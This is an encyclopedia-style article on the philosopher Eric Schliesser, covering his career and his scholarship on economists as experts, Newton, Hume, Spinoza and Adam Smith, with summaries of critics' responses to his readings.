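# Eric Schliesser: career, scholarship and public writing

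## Education and university posts

Eric Schliesser (born in Amsterdam in 1971) is a historian of philosophy and professor of political theory at the University of Amsterdam. Most of his scholarship concerns the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He has written on Isaac Newton, Baruch Spinoza, David Hume, Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy, the French philosopher who translated Smith's moral theory and replied to it in letters. He also keeps a philosophy blog, *Digressions & Impressions*.

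Schliesser's chair is in a department of political science. Many people who teach political theory, the branch of the discipline concerned with what governments ought to do and by what right, trained as philosophers, and much of their material comes from old books. Schliesser's work also has a more specific connection to the field. When the University of Amsterdam announced his appointment in 2015, it noted that his interest in the Chicago school of economics, the free-market tradition of Milton Friedman and George Stigler, had drawn him to the political role of economists as experts. Economists who advise ministers share in governing without having been elected, so political theorists have good reason to ask on what terms they should do so.

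### From political science to Newton

In an interview with Daniel Rhodes for the philosophy magazine *Epoché*, Schliesser described his education, starting with secondary school in the Netherlands. His classics teacher there, Rob Brouwer, led a group that read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* in German. Schliesser suspects that the wine and the company kept him from understanding any of it.

At Tufts University, near Boston, Schliesser wanted to use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to model the integration of the European Union, and he thinks most of his teachers expected him to make a career in political science. He recalls that even days before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, political scientists had not grasped that this was likely. This failure made him want to know how a science gets started and how to do it properly, so he signed up for a class on Newton's *Principia*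 (1687), which set out the laws of motion and universal gravitation.

George Smith taught the class. He was still working out what Newton's method had been, and the students watched him do it. He would also set up a telescope on a freezing night so that they could imagine being Galileo. Schliesser says the class changed his life, but he also credits two seminars he took in the same term, one on Hobbes with the political theorist Rob Devigne and another on Milton with Michael Fixler.

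The Tufts philosophers included Daniel Dennett, Norman Daniels, Helen Cartwright and Jody Azzouni. Schliesser credits Hugo Bedau, a scholar of Jeremy Bentham and a leading critic of the death penalty, with shaping the department's character. Schliesser did not share Bedau's taste for casuistry, the close moral analysis of particular cases, but admired him for doing first-rate scholarship while treating philosophy as a form of social activism. Jeff McConnell, an adjunct lecturer, was perhaps the first to suggest graduate school in philosophy to him.

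Schliesser went to the University of Chicago, where Martha Nussbaum was one of his teachers. He told Rhodes that for his first decade or so in philosophy he learned mainly from people, and that books began to influence him in the same way only later. He was looking back some twenty-five years, and such memories tend to become tidier with time, but his dissertation supports his account.

### The dissertation

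The University of Chicago awarded Schliesser his doctorate in December 2002. His dissertation was titled *Indispensable Hume: From Isaac Newton's Natural Philosophy to Adam Smith's "Science of Man"*. Natural philosophy was Newton's name for the study of nature, and the science of man was Hume's project of studying human nature by experience and then basing the other sciences on it.

In the second chapter, Schliesser argues that Hume's project could not play that role because Hume did not know enough about Newton. In his view, Hume tried to limit what science could be about without looking at what scientists did. Schliesser tests this argument on Hume's account of causation and on the "missing shade of blue", a puzzle Hume raised against his own theory. Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, yet he granted that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could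 probably picture the missing shade.

In the third chapter, Schliesser turns to Adam Smith. He asks how people come to accept a scientific theory, and whether accepting it can be reasonable if feelings such as wonder prompted their inquiry. He finds the answer in Smith's moral psychology, in the impartial spectator, the imagined onlooker from whose standpoint people judge conduct. On this reading, inquirers answer to shared norms much as moral agents do, so their results can deserve belief even if sentiment started the inquiry. Schliesser reads Smith, who wrote after Newton, as a realist about science rather than a sceptic.

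Chapter four is about the method Smith followed in the *Wealth of Nations*. According to Schliesser, Smith built a model of how an economy would regularly behave and then looked for departures from it. Each departure indicates a social cause that the model left out. The economist improves the theory by adding that cause, then looks for further departures, and this process has no fixed end. As support, Schliesser cites Smith's essay on the history of astronomy, where Smith attacks Descartes for explaining such departures away. The class on the *Principia* seems to have influenced this chapter.

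The last two chapters are about politics and about philosophy itself. Schliesser argues that the *Wealth of Nations* was for the working poor, and he labels Smith an "Incremental Redistributionist". In his view, Smith's respect for property does not rule out redistribution, since Smith took over Hume's criticism of John Locke on property and was far from absolute in defending property rights. He also admits that Smith appeals to "humanity" in the book without ever justifying the appeal. The final chapter is about what philosophy is good for in a commercial society. Rousseau had prized self-sufficiency, while Hume had prized independence. Smith sided with Hume, but thought that friendship between equals is worth more than wealth once people have met their basic needs.

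The second chapter argues that Hume did not know Newton's work well, but the title's description of him as "indispensable" still makes sense. Hume supplied the project that Smith continued, and positions on property and independence that Smith adopted.

### Syracuse, Leiden, Ghent, Amsterdam

Schliesser's posts in the years after his doctorate are the hardest to date. His University of Amsterdam staff page lists Syracuse University, in New York State, and then Leiden University, in the Netherlands, among his earlier employers, but gives no years for either. He was teaching philosophy at Leiden by November 2007, so he presumably worked at Syracuse before then.

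Schliesser next worked at Ghent University in Flanders, Belgium. His page in the Flemish research database, researchportal.be's *Eric Schliesser*, lists him in the Department of Philosophy and Moral Sciences from 1 February 2010 to 30 September 2017. He has written that he moved to Flanders in 2009; the dates may both be right if he moved some months before his contract began. He held a research professorship funded by the university's Special Research Fund (BOF). He also co-founded the Ghent Complex Systems Institute, an interdisciplinary group that studied critical events in complex social systems.

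The database lists nine projects under his name. Several have the kind of funding that goes to doctoral students and junior fellows, so he probably supervised those projects rather than doing the research himself.

| Subject | Dates | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's "realm of ends" in a secular form | Oct 2008 – Jul 2012 | BOF, FWO fellowship |
| Obscurity in Descartes' physiology | Feb 2010 – Jul 2016 | BOF research professorship |
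| Spinoza's criticism of natural science | Oct 2010 – Sep 2015 | BOF doctoral project |
| Experiments as series (first grant) | Oct 2010 – Sep 2014 | BOF, FWO fellowship |
| The metaphysics and mathematics of collision | Jan 2011 – Dec 2016 | FWO research project |
| Leonhard Euler's optics and his study of nature | Oct 2011 – Sep 2015 | BOF, FWO fellowship |
| Indeterminism and instability in nineteenth-century physics | Sep 2012 – Dec 2013 | BOF doctoral project |
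| Experiments as series (second grant) | Oct 2012 – Sep 2016 | BOF, FWO fellowship |
| Anti-mathematicism in philosophy | Jan 2015 – Dec 2020 | FWO research project |

None of the nine has "economics" in its title. From the grants alone, one would have expected his next chair to be in the history and philosophy of science.

Schliesser's next post was in political science at the University of Amsterdam. On 20 March 2015 the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog reported, under the heading *Amsterdam offers Chair to Schliesser*, that the political science department wanted him for its chair in political theory and that he would "almost certainly" accept. According to his entry in the university's register of professors, he became a full professor on 1 April 2015, with a chair in *Politicologie, in het bijzonder politieke theorie* (political science, in particular political theory). His Ghent affiliation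 overlapped with the new post by two and a half years, perhaps because several of the projects there had not yet ended.

He has kept the Amsterdam chair while holding two visiting fellowships in the United States. He was a visiting fellow at the University of Arizona in autumn 2022, as announced in the Freedom Center's *Eric Schliesser*. For 2025–26 he held a faculty fellowship at the Center for Ethics of Tulane University's Murphy Institute, in New Orleans. In July 2026 the Murphy Institute's *Eric Schliesser* described that fellowship in the past tense and still listed him as professor of political science at Amsterdam.

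### Economists as experts

His published work on Chicago economics goes back at least to 2005, when he wrote a paper for *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* that discussed Galileo alongside Milton Friedman. Friedman had argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples was the law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum but still works well for a ball dropped from a roof.

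In an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Schliesser argues that measurable constants help a theory to constrain data. For instance, physicists can find *g* by dropping weights or by timing a pendulum, and if the two answers disagree, they have something definite to explain. This bears on the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that no experiment can refute a hypothesis in isolation because a scientist can always blame some other assumption. Schliesser thinks the thesis does little damage to working science, since theories drive further research. Economists have few constants of this kind, if any, which makes the comparison with physics uncomfortable for them.

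A decade later he had moved on from how economists reason to what they owe the people who act on their advice. *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices* (2015), a chapter he wrote with Merel Lefevere, starts from a Dutch case. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, the CPB, published a study of its own mistakes. The agency had not considered that such a failure might bring down world trade, and its approach to modelling could not account for events of that kind. In the study, the CPB repeatedly pointed out that all the other forecasting agencies had missed the danger too. Lefevere and Schliesser call this "The-Everybody-Did-It" syndrome. The CPB's economists saw the shared error as a mitigating circumstance, but the two philosophers see it as evidence of collective negligence.

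Their argument draws on the work of Heather Douglas, the philosopher of science who did most to revive the idea of inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Douglas holds that scientists who give advice must consider the consequences of being wrong. They are reckless if they knowingly run an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

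The judgement then depends on what the scientist "ought to have noticed", and Douglas takes that standard from the scientist's peers. She reasons that scientists constantly talk and compete with one another, so news of a danger spreads. Nobody can blame James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, for the atomic bomb. By early 1939, however, physicists were openly discussing what nuclear fission might do, and from then on it was fair to expect any of them to consider it.

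Lefevere and Schliesser raise three objections to Douglas. First, scientists often do not talk to one another in the way her account requires. Military research is secret, trading houses guard their financial models, engineers patent before they publish, and nobody can read everything even when it is all open. Lefevere and Schliesser suggest that Douglas has assumed something like an efficient market in ideas. Second, her standard is circular. If the members of a field decide what a reasonable member should foresee, a warning they ignored never becomes part of the standard, so it has no bearing on blame even if it was right. Third, she leaves out the character of the community itself, which they think can be morally at fault even when its science is going well.

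This last claim is the boldest, because it makes a community responsible for consequences that none of its members foresaw. A defender of the forecasters might say that blame requires a real chance to have acted otherwise, and that people whose models cannot represent a banking collapse had no such chance. Lefevere and Schliesser could best answer that the fault lies earlier, in the habits of a field where everyone had come to rely on the same sort of model. In keeping with that answer, they argue that a community that wants to guide policy should practise what they call active pluralism, creating the conditions for rival approaches to flourish, since unanimity breeds closed minds and overconfident experts. But the people who seek economists' advice may not want pluralism. According to the chapter, economists had promoted tools that give a single stable figure since the 1940s, partly because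 such figures made them attractive as advisers.

Pluralism also takes time, which George Stigler, Friedman's colleague at Chicago and a 1982 Nobel laureate, thought badly spent. Schliesser quotes him in a commentary printed in Douglas's *The Rightful Place of Science*: "An extremist is an intellectual lunatic." Stigler accepted that a lone dissenter occasionally proves to be a Galileo, but thought that giving every dissenter a careful hearing would waste a great deal of effort. Schliesser reads this as a cost-benefit argument for treating science as a machine for producing consensus. It allows scientists to ignore some excellent objections along with the silly ones, and he thinks the foreseeable result is a strong bias towards what the field already believes.

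He prefers Douglas's view that science gets its authority from evidence and a culture of mutual criticism. But he treats this as an ideal to work towards and thinks science currently falls short of it. Journal articles help people get jobs as well as record findings, so referees do not always encourage dissent. He suspects that laboratory directors' power over their junior staff's careers does even more harm.

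Douglas gives each scientist much of the responsibility for considering the public consequences of research. Schliesser told Rhodes that he would like science organised so that individual scientists can keep mainly to questions of knowledge, while the social structure of science takes care of society's needs. That structure would include people he calls "aggregators", roughly the experts who deal with influential sections of the public.

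The aggregator proposal is a sketch with an obvious difficulty. Douglas thinks that often only the scientists who did the work can fully appreciate what might follow from an error in it, and an aggregator is further removed from the work. The CPB already looks much like an aggregator, since it turns economic research into forecasts that ministers can use, and it missed the crash along with everyone else. Aggregators would presumably need active pluralism as much as the scientists do. It is also unclear who should do the job. Douglas's own plan for better public discussion of science gives philosophers a large part as go-betweens, but Schliesser doubts that most of them are equipped for it. In his own efforts in that direction, he has taught courses jointly with civil servants and tries to do research with them.

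## Newton, Hume and Spinoza on the authority of science

Much of Schliesser's historical work is about the authority that physics gained over philosophy after Newton's *Principia*, an older case of the kind of authority economists have over ministers who cannot check their models. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether empty space is possible and whether one body can act on another without touching it. Newton's laws accounted for the planets and the tides, and they seemed to answer these questions too. This raised the question of whether philosophers must accept those answers because the physics works.

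### Newton's challenge

Schliesser (2010), in *Newton's Challenge to Philosophy*, named "Newton's Challenge" a set of connected views that became influential after Newton's success. People who held them used the authority of natural philosophy, especially mechanics, to settle debates within philosophy. Schliesser's examples include the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler, who argued in a 1748 essay that the laws of motion are beyond doubt and make no sense without absolute space and time, which do not depend on the bodies in them. He concluded that metaphysicians who called space and time imaginary had to be wrong, however good their arguments looked.

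This is a stronger claim than that Newton influenced philosophers. A philosopher influenced by Newton can borrow a method or a metaphor and still judge for himself what it proves, whereas Euler wanted that judgment to rest on physics. A philosopher can also feel the challenge while accepting rather little of Newton. Schliesser's example is George Berkeley, the Irish bishop who denied that matter exists outside minds. Schliesser finds five counter-strategies in Berkeley's writings, which suggests that Berkeley was aware of the challenge.

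Schliesser attributes only part of this to Newton. He finds eight further arguments in the writings of Newtonians such as Colin Maclaurin in Scotland and Willem 's Gravesande in the Netherlands. It is also difficult to describe the dispute as physics overruling philosophy because, as Janiak and Schliesser point out in their edited collection *Interpreting Newton*, the two were not yet separate fields. The dispute over who had final authority presumably helped to separate them.

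Newton's contribution to the authority of science is clearest in his fourth rule for the study of nature, which he added to the third edition of the *Principia* in 1726. Under this rule, inquirers treat a proposition drawn from the phenomena by induction as true, or very nearly true, until further phenomena correct it, and they disregard rival hypotheses in the meantime. A philosopher who finds gravity unintelligible therefore has no grounds to object unless he also offers observational evidence.

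### Hume's limits on physics

On the usual reading, Hume seems to have gladly accepted Newton's authority and set out to explain the mind as Newton had explained the heavens. In the subtitle of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume calls the book an attempt to bring the experimental method into moral subjects. He also wrote of an "attraction" between ideas to match the attraction between bodies, and his rules for judging causes resemble Newton's.

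Schliesser wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hume's Newtonianism and Anti-Newtonianism* (2007) and revised it with the philosopher Tamás Demeter in 2020. He grants that Hume wanted readers to see Newton as a kind of model, but he thinks Hume gave the science of man authority over physics, the reverse of the usual reading. Hume states in the introduction to the *Treatise* that mathematics and natural philosophy depend "in some measure" on the science of man, because people pursue them with human faculties. Anyone who knows the limits of those faculties can therefore tell physicists where to stop. Hume also expected his own science to be far more useful than Newton's.

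Hume limited physics mainly through his principle that simple ideas copy impressions. People see the moon move, but nobody has an impression of a force pulling it. Hume concluded that words like "force" can refer, at best, to effects or to events that regularly go together. He knew that Newton believed gravity really exists and causes motion, since he remarked in a footnote that Newton never meant to strip natural causes of their power. Schliesser and Demeter therefore think that when Hume described a physics confined to appearances as the Newtonian philosophy "rightly understood", he was prescribing how people ought to read Newton.

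Hume's account of causation conflicts with Newton's physics. In the *Treatise*, Hume requires a cause to be next to its effect in space and time, to come before it, and to go with it constantly. One billiard ball striking another meets all three conditions, but gravity is hard to reconcile with two of them. Even the most distant particles in Newton's universe attract each other, so a cause need not be next to its effect. A force also produces acceleration at the moment it acts, so the cause does not come first. Hume's account fits the older mechanical philosophy, whose followers explained nature by the collisions of bodies, much better than it fits Newton's theory, which displaced that philosophy. In *Newton and Hume*, a survey that takes neither side, Matias Slavov finds the same tension.

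However, Hume called the priority of causes a matter "of no great importance", and he dropped the requirement of contiguity from his later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He eventually asked readers to look for his philosophy in the *Enquiry*, not the *Treatise*, which he called a juvenile work. The clearest evidence of a clash over causation thus comes from the book he disowned. The argument about impressions is better supported, since he kept it in the *Enquiry*.

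The Hume scholar Graciela de Pierris defends a version of the usual reading, and her disagreement with Schliesser centers on Newton's third rule. Newton held that if every body we can experiment on has a certain quality, we should ascribe that quality to all bodies. He used this rule to extend gravity from apples and moons to every particle in the universe. De Pierris thinks Hume adopted it as the foundation of his own method.

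Schliesser, drawing on work with Yoram Hazony, thinks Hume replaced it. He points to the seventh of Hume's own rules, on effects that grow and shrink with their causes. Hume warns against generalising from a few experiments, because moderate heat gives pleasure but more heat gives pain. If the same caution applies to gravity, Newton's law describes a certain range of human experience, and extending it beyond that range is only a hypothesis.

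The connection to gravity is an inference, though, because Hume's example is a feeling and he does not mention Newton when he states the rule. Schliesser and Demeter rely on how closely his wording follows a corollary in the *Principia*, which is slightly in tension with their doubts about how much of that book Hume had read. De Pierris can also cite a line in the *Enquiry* where Hume calls the production of motion by impulse and gravity "an universal law". Schliesser and Demeter answer that Hume meant a law without exceptions on Earth, since his other examples there are that fire burns and water suffocates. Their answer is reasonable but does not rule out her reading.

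Schliesser and Demeter call Hume's caution prophetic, because subatomic particles turned out to behave very differently from larger bodies. But on this reading, Hume would also have had astronomers treat the return of Halley's comet as a guess, although it came back in 1759 within about a month of the date Alexis Clairaut had calculated from Newton's theory.

Hume was still indebted to Newton. In the *Opticks*, his book on light, Newton separated white light into colours by experiment. Schliesser and Demeter see a similar method in Hume, who compares cases of human behaviour to isolate the principles behind them. The passages on this method draw heavily on Demeter's book about Hume, so they are probably his contribution. They soften the position of Schliesser, who had titled a 2009 paper "Hume's Attack on Newton's Philosophy".

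The two also complain that even historically minded Hume scholars seldom know Newton's physics in detail. Schliesser has tried to address this as an editor. With Zvi Biener he edited *Newton and Empiricism* (2014), ten essays that grew out of a conference in Pittsburgh, and with Chris Smeenk he edited *The Oxford Handbook of Newton*. Katherine Brading, in her review of *Newton and Empiricism*, thought the essays offered new ways to approach Newton for people who know early modern philosophy but not Newton.

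Hume returned to the authority of science in the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published after his death. Cleanthes, who defends a Newtonian argument that the order of nature proves a designer, says that a sceptic cannot accept everyday reasoning and reject the reasoning of astronomers. Even monks and inquisitors, he adds, have had to give up their opposition to Copernicus. He then claims the same authority for theology, using Newton's challenge to defend religion. Philo, the sceptic, has no immediate reply. In the rest of the work he attacks the inference from physics to God without disputing the physics. Schliesser and Demeter suggest that by then nobody could openly challenge the authority of science, so a critic of natural religion had to separate it from science.

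### Spinoza and the limits of measurement

Spinoza died in 1677, ten years before Newton published the *Principia*. But Galileo and Christiaan Huygens had already begun to treat motion mathematically, and scholars have usually thought Spinoza supported their project. He ground lenses, wrote a textbook on Descartes' physics and denied miracles. His *Ethics* is set out like a geometry book, with axioms and proofs.

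In *Spinoza and the Philosophy of Science*, Schliesser (2018) argues that this picture is misleading. His central text is a letter on the infinite to Lodewijk Meyer, in which Spinoza says that number, time and measure are only ways of thinking, "or rather, of imagining". In Spinoza's theory of knowledge, imagination never gives an adequate grasp of anything. Yet physicists need time and measure to assign a velocity or a path to a body. Schliesser concludes that Spinoza denied the science of motion any privileged status as knowledge.

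Spinoza's reason is that every piece of nature has infinitely many connections to the rest. To measure something, an inquirer has to treat one piece separately and so, he thought, loses what would explain it. Schliesser summarizes this as the view that one needs to know everything to know anything. In a letter to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society in London, Spinoza compares human beings to a tiny worm living in blood. The worm would take each particle for a whole and would have no idea how the blood as a whole governs its parts.

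Huygens is a good test case because Spinoza knew him and owned his 1673 book on the pendulum clock. A swinging pendulum is a falling body that keeps time, so Huygens could use it to measure the pull of gravity to as many as four significant figures. Spinoza seems to have been unmoved. As Schliesser reads him, even a perfect clock would not give adequate knowledge of how long things last, because it does not show why they begin and cease to exist.

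Spinoza was also unwilling to let experiments settle the dispute over empty space. Robert Boyle argued that his air pump could produce a vacuum, but Spinoza held that there is none in nature, because extended substance, when the intellect conceives it properly, is infinite and indivisible. He performed experiments himself, including one on water pressure in a tube, but thought they yielded only probabilities. In a note to Part V of the *Ethics*, he writes that we conceive things as actual either as existing at a certain time and place or as following from the nature of God. On Schliesser's reading, the highest knowledge is of the second kind and so lies outside what physicists study.

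Other passages seem more favorable to mathematics. In the appendix to Part I of the *Ethics*, Spinoza credits it with showing people a standard of truth that does not depend on purposes. Schliesser points out that Spinoza immediately adds that other causes could have done the same, and soon afterwards mocks philosophers who hear harmony in the motions of the heavens. Schliesser regards the book's axioms and proofs as a way of teaching, and so not as evidence about whether nature is mathematical.

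A more serious difficulty is that Spinoza thought people can have adequate knowledge of what all bodies share, including motion and rest, which seems like a foundation for physics. Schliesser answers that this knowledge is qualitative: all bodies can move or rest, and can move faster or slower. He also notes that Spinoza has no equivalent of Descartes' law that bodies left to themselves tend to move in straight lines. Spinoza's principles therefore allow a body to circle forever with no outside cause, which would make it hard for a physicist to tell which motions need explaining.

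*Spinoza on space and motion* calls the view of Schliesser and others "a mistaken position", but assumes this and leaves the defence for elsewhere. Homan (2021) makes a fuller case for the opposing view in a book on Spinoza's mathematics. He argues that geometrical figures are real features of Spinoza's world and have a role in a scientific method of forming hypotheses and testing their consequences.

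The letter to Meyer can support either side. Spinoza's examples of things that the imagination cannot grasp are substance and eternity, and a physicist timing a pendulum makes no claim about either. This suggests that Spinoza's target is narrower than Schliesser thinks. But Spinoza also ridicules people who try to understand "the course of nature" through number and measure, which seems to include Huygens. The wording supports Schliesser's broader reading, but that reading relies heavily on the letter.

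If Schliesser is right, Spinoza was less isolated than he now looks. In *The uses and abuses of mathematics in early modern philosophy*, their introduction to a journal issue on the theme, Demeter and Schliesser (2019) observe that the ideal of describing nature mathematically, which scientists now take for granted, was once open to dispute. The issue includes papers on Descartes' view that mathematics has limited uses and on the English philosopher Margaret Cavendish.

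### Newton's own metaphysics

*Newton's Metaphysics: Essays* (Schliesser 2021) collects new and older papers on the views about God, matter, space and time that accompanied Newton's physics. In his review, *Eric Schliesser. Newton's Metaphysics* (2024), Marius Stan says the book has no master argument, which he thinks is fitting because Newton never worked out a system.

According to Schliesser, Newton agreed with Spinoza that space is actually infinite and that, strictly speaking, God is the only substance. Newton and his followers nevertheless attacked "Spinozism", a label for identifying God with nature, denying purposes in the physical world and making everything the result of blind necessity. Here, too, they used physics to decide a question in metaphysics, objecting that nobody who held such views could explain the origin of motion or the stability of the planetary system by the standards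 of Newtonian mechanics.

The essay on gravity deals with a puzzle in Newton's own position. He insisted that gravity is real but denied that it is essential to matter. An earlier version, Schliesser (2008), in *Without God*, offers a way to hold both, at least for the mid-1680s, when Newton was drafting the *Principia*:

1. Each body has a disposition to gravitate, and this disposition is at least part of the cause of gravity.
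2. The force of gravity is that disposition at work.
3. The disposition goes to work only when there is another body that also has it. Newton wrote of the "shared action" of two bodies.
4. God could have created matter without the disposition, so gravity is not essential to matter.

It follows from Schliesser's reading that a particle alone in the universe would have the disposition to gravitate but exert no force. Schliesser took a hint for this from Howard Stein, a philosopher who did much to revive interest in Newton's metaphysics, but he disagrees with Stein about the lone particle. Stein thinks that for Newton one body can generate a field of gravity by itself. No measurement could settle the disagreement, because detecting a pull requires a second body. The evidence has to come from what Newton wrote, and Schliesser himself calls Newton's treatment of the question speculative.

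Stan describes the account of gravity as novel and accepts much of the book's approach. He agrees with Schliesser that a fruitful interpretation can sometimes be worth more than one with direct textual support, and finds it plausible that scholars must follow how Newton's views changed. He is more guarded about the essay on time, where Schliesser argues that Newton's "absolute" time and "true" time are different, a view Stan calls "provocative".

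Stan also sees a tension in Newton that the book brings out. Newton learned to turn problems about matter and force into empirical ones, yet as he aged he spoke increasingly of God's designs without seeking strong evidence for them. Schliesser's last essay suggests an answer. Newton thought that only purposes could produce the order his theory described in the heavens, so he counted each success of the theory as further knowledge of God's design. This makes Newton consistent only if one already accepts that order requires a designer, which Hume's Philo attacked. Stan's only outright complaint is about the publisher's typesetting.

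Other critics have gone further, and Schliesser answers several of them, including Brading and Andrew Janiak, in two postscripts. The historian Dmitri Levitin has since rejected the whole book's premise. Brading (2025) reports in *In search of the historical Newton* that Levitin maintains that Newton's natural philosophy contains no metaphysics and that Newton looked only for regularities in the phenomena that mathematics can express. The essay on gravity would then answer a question Newton chose not to ask. Schliesser's best evidence against this is Newton's insistence that gravity "really exists", a claim that someone interested only in regularities had no need to make. Levitin's Newton is also very close to the one Hume recommended, and Hume seems to have known that the real Newton believed in more than regularities.

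## Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy

Adam Smith, Hume's close friend, explains moral judgment in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) through sympathy, the capacity to share or reconstruct another person's feelings. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he explains prices, wages and trade largely through self-interest. Scholars argued for decades about whether the two books contradict each other before largely agreeing that they do not. Schliesser goes much further in *Adam Smith: Systematic Philosopher and Public Thinker* (2017), arguing that both books belong to one system, along with Smith's essays on astronomy, the senses and the origin of language.

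### What "systematic" and "public" mean

Schliesser defines a system as a body of thought with coherent and connected explanatory principles. Carrasco (2019), in *Book Review*, distinguishes two projects in Schliesser's account of Smith. The first, anthropic philosophy, covers the social, moral and economic conditions for harmony in society and includes most of Smith's two major books. The second is a "system of scientific systems", which includes metaphysics, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science. Smith defined philosophy as the science of nature's connecting principles, so on this reading he also wanted to connect the two projects.

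Schliesser concludes that sympathy, as Smith describes it, involves reasoning about causes and about what would happen if things were different. For example, someone judging whether a neighbour's anger is proper has to know what provoked it and whether it is in proportion to the provocation. She also has to imagine how she would feel in his place. Smith's views on causation therefore matter to his ethics.

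"Public thinker" refers to how Smith saw his own role. He published only two big books, but he proposed dozens of large reforms in them, and politicians consulted him on finance. Henry C. Clark, in his review *Adam Smith*, notes that Schliesser's Smith distinguished sharply between his published and unpublished work, and deliberately ordered most of his unpublished papers burned. Schliesser therefore pays little attention to the "Lectures on Jurisprudence", two sets of student notes from the 1760s that other scholars use heavily. He can still use the essays on astronomy and the senses because Smith exempted them from the fire. Smith's reasons for sparing them are uncertain. In *Toland and Adam Smith's Posthumous Work*, Schliesser (2014) offers an explanation he calls speculative, tracing hints in the essays to Spinozism and the freethinker John Toland.

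Clark also raises an obvious difficulty for anyone who calls Smith systematic. In a late addition to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith attacks the "man of system", who imagines that he can arrange the members of a society like pieces on a chessboard. Schliesser can answer this objection fairly easily, because Smith's target is a politician who forces a plan on people, and a philosopher can have a system of explanations without wanting to impose it on anyone. In the same passage Smith even grants that a statesman may need some systematic idea of good policy and law.

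### Innate ideas and Newton's astronomy

The theory of mind is harder to defend. Schliesser denies that Smith followed Hume in tracing every idea to experience. In an extract printed in Marginal Revolution's *Adam Smith* (2017), he writes that Smith "relies crucially on innate ideas and innate mental structure". His main evidence is Smith's essay on the external senses, where Smith observes that bodily appetites include some preconception of the pleasure of satisfying them, and that the sense of smell suggests something outside the body.

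Ben-Moshe, in *Review of Eric Schliesser's Adam Smith*, thinks these remarks are too slight to support such a large conclusion. Schliesser has a better case on appetites than Ben-Moshe allows, because Smith says that the preconception comes long before experience. If ideas of pleasure copied pleasures already felt, as Hume thought, nobody could have such an idea that early.

Smith's texts support an innate structure for appetite and perception, but not for morality. Smith wrote that everyone has an idea of "exact propriety and perfection", and Schliesser finds innate content in it. But as Ben-Moshe points out, Smith says explicitly that people form this idea gradually from observations.

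Smith's essay on the history of astronomy raises the question of whether he thought Newton's theory was true. Smith treats scientific systems as inventions that calm the imagination when events seem disconnected. On that view, Newton's might simply be the most calming system so far. Near the end, however, Smith admits that he has slipped into writing as if Newton's principles were the real chains that hold nature together.

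Schliesser reads Smith as a realist, as he did in his dissertation, though a modest one. On this reading, Smith thinks science can discover real causes, but later inquiry may correct its findings. Schliesser argues for this partly by comparing Smith with Hume in *Copernican Revolutions Revisited in Adam Smith by way of David Hume* (2009). Both men admired Galileo and described his method in strikingly similar language. But Smith appreciated the arguments from forces that Huygens and Newton later gave for the Earth's rotation, while Hume seemed blind to them and increasingly treated Galileo as the hero of the Copernican revolution.

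One such argument is that a spinning Earth should bulge at the equator. French expeditions to Lapland and Peru measured the Earth's shape, and Smith wrote that their observations had fully confirmed Newton's system. This supports Schliesser's reading, since a system could calm the imagination without correctly predicting the Earth's shape.

Smith was sometimes more confident than the evidence justified. According to AdamSmithWorks' *A Modern Scientist Considers Smith's History of Astronomy*, he overpraised Newton's theory of the Moon around the time Clairaut and other astronomers were struggling to make it fit the Moon's observed motion. In *Truth or coherence?*, Fiori takes a position between the two readings, arguing that Smith never doubted that an external world exists but held that perceptions and theories reconstruct it by procedures of their own. Schliesser's realism is modest enough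 that his view and Fiori's may not differ much.

### Long-run and short-run explanations

In discussing Smith's account of society, Schliesser relies on what he calls Smithian social explanation, which traces a long-run social outcome to stable human propensities whose effects nobody foresaw or intended. He described four distinguishing features of it to Rhodes and mentioned the division of labour as an example.

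Smith traced the division of labour to a human propensity to barter. He imagined a tribe of hunters in which one man makes bows more skilfully than the rest. The man exchanges them for meat, finds that he gets more this way than by hunting, and becomes a kind of armourer. This explanation is causal, because Smith thinks that specialisation follows necessarily from the propensity, however slowly. Schliesser compares it to human mortality, since people are certain to die but the date is uncertain. The explanation is also historical, because the propensity can operate for thousands of years and lead to results, such as a pin factory, that the first bow-maker could not have predicted and so could not have intended.

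Once people can see the benefits, the process reinforces itself, because those who gain from the new arrangement help prevent a return to the old one. Finally, the explanation supports counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise. Smith argued that without the propensity to barter, everyone would have had to provide everything for themselves.

Schliesser also finds this pattern in Hume, Rousseau and Bernard Mandeville, the satirist who argued that private vices produce public benefits, and he does not claim that Smith invented it. Its weak point is that the date of the outcome is uncertain, so a defender can always reply that an expected outcome has not happened yet. Smith's own example is easier to test, because he added that specialisation depends on the size of the market. He noted that in the remote Scottish Highlands a farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and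 brewer.

Schliesser reserves the term "invisible hand" for a much shorter process, although readers often use it for any process of this kind. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith describes a merchant choosing where to invest. If profits are about equal, the merchant prefers to keep his capital at home, where he can watch it and knows whom to trust. His money then employs people in his own country and adds to its output, although he was thinking only of his own security and gain. The merchant does not know he has this effect, but a well-informed observer could have told him at the time, whereas nobody could have told the bow-maker about the pin factory.

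The distinction separates Schliesser from a more familiar view. *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, a comment in *Econ Journal Watch*, treats the phrase "invisible hand" as a symbol for processes that help societies prosper in ways individuals "neither intend nor comprehend". For Schliesser, only the person acting has to be ignorant of the effect. He infers that a merchant who understood it could also invest at home for the right reason. Smith offers little support for this inference. He wrote that the merchant "frequently" serves society better by pursuing his own interest than by trying to serve it, which allows some exceptions, but he added that he had never known much good come from people who affected to trade for the public good.

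Ben-Moshe also finds the book so modular that it is hard to see how the parts of Smith's system connect. Smithian social explanation gives Schliesser his best reply to this complaint, too. Clark also finds that the book lacks a seamless unity. He notes that Schliesser assembled some of it from papers written over nearly fifteen years, but thinks the range of Smith's interests is probably the more important reason. Carrasco is more favourable, and counts the interplay between separate modules and a vision of the whole among the book's achievements.

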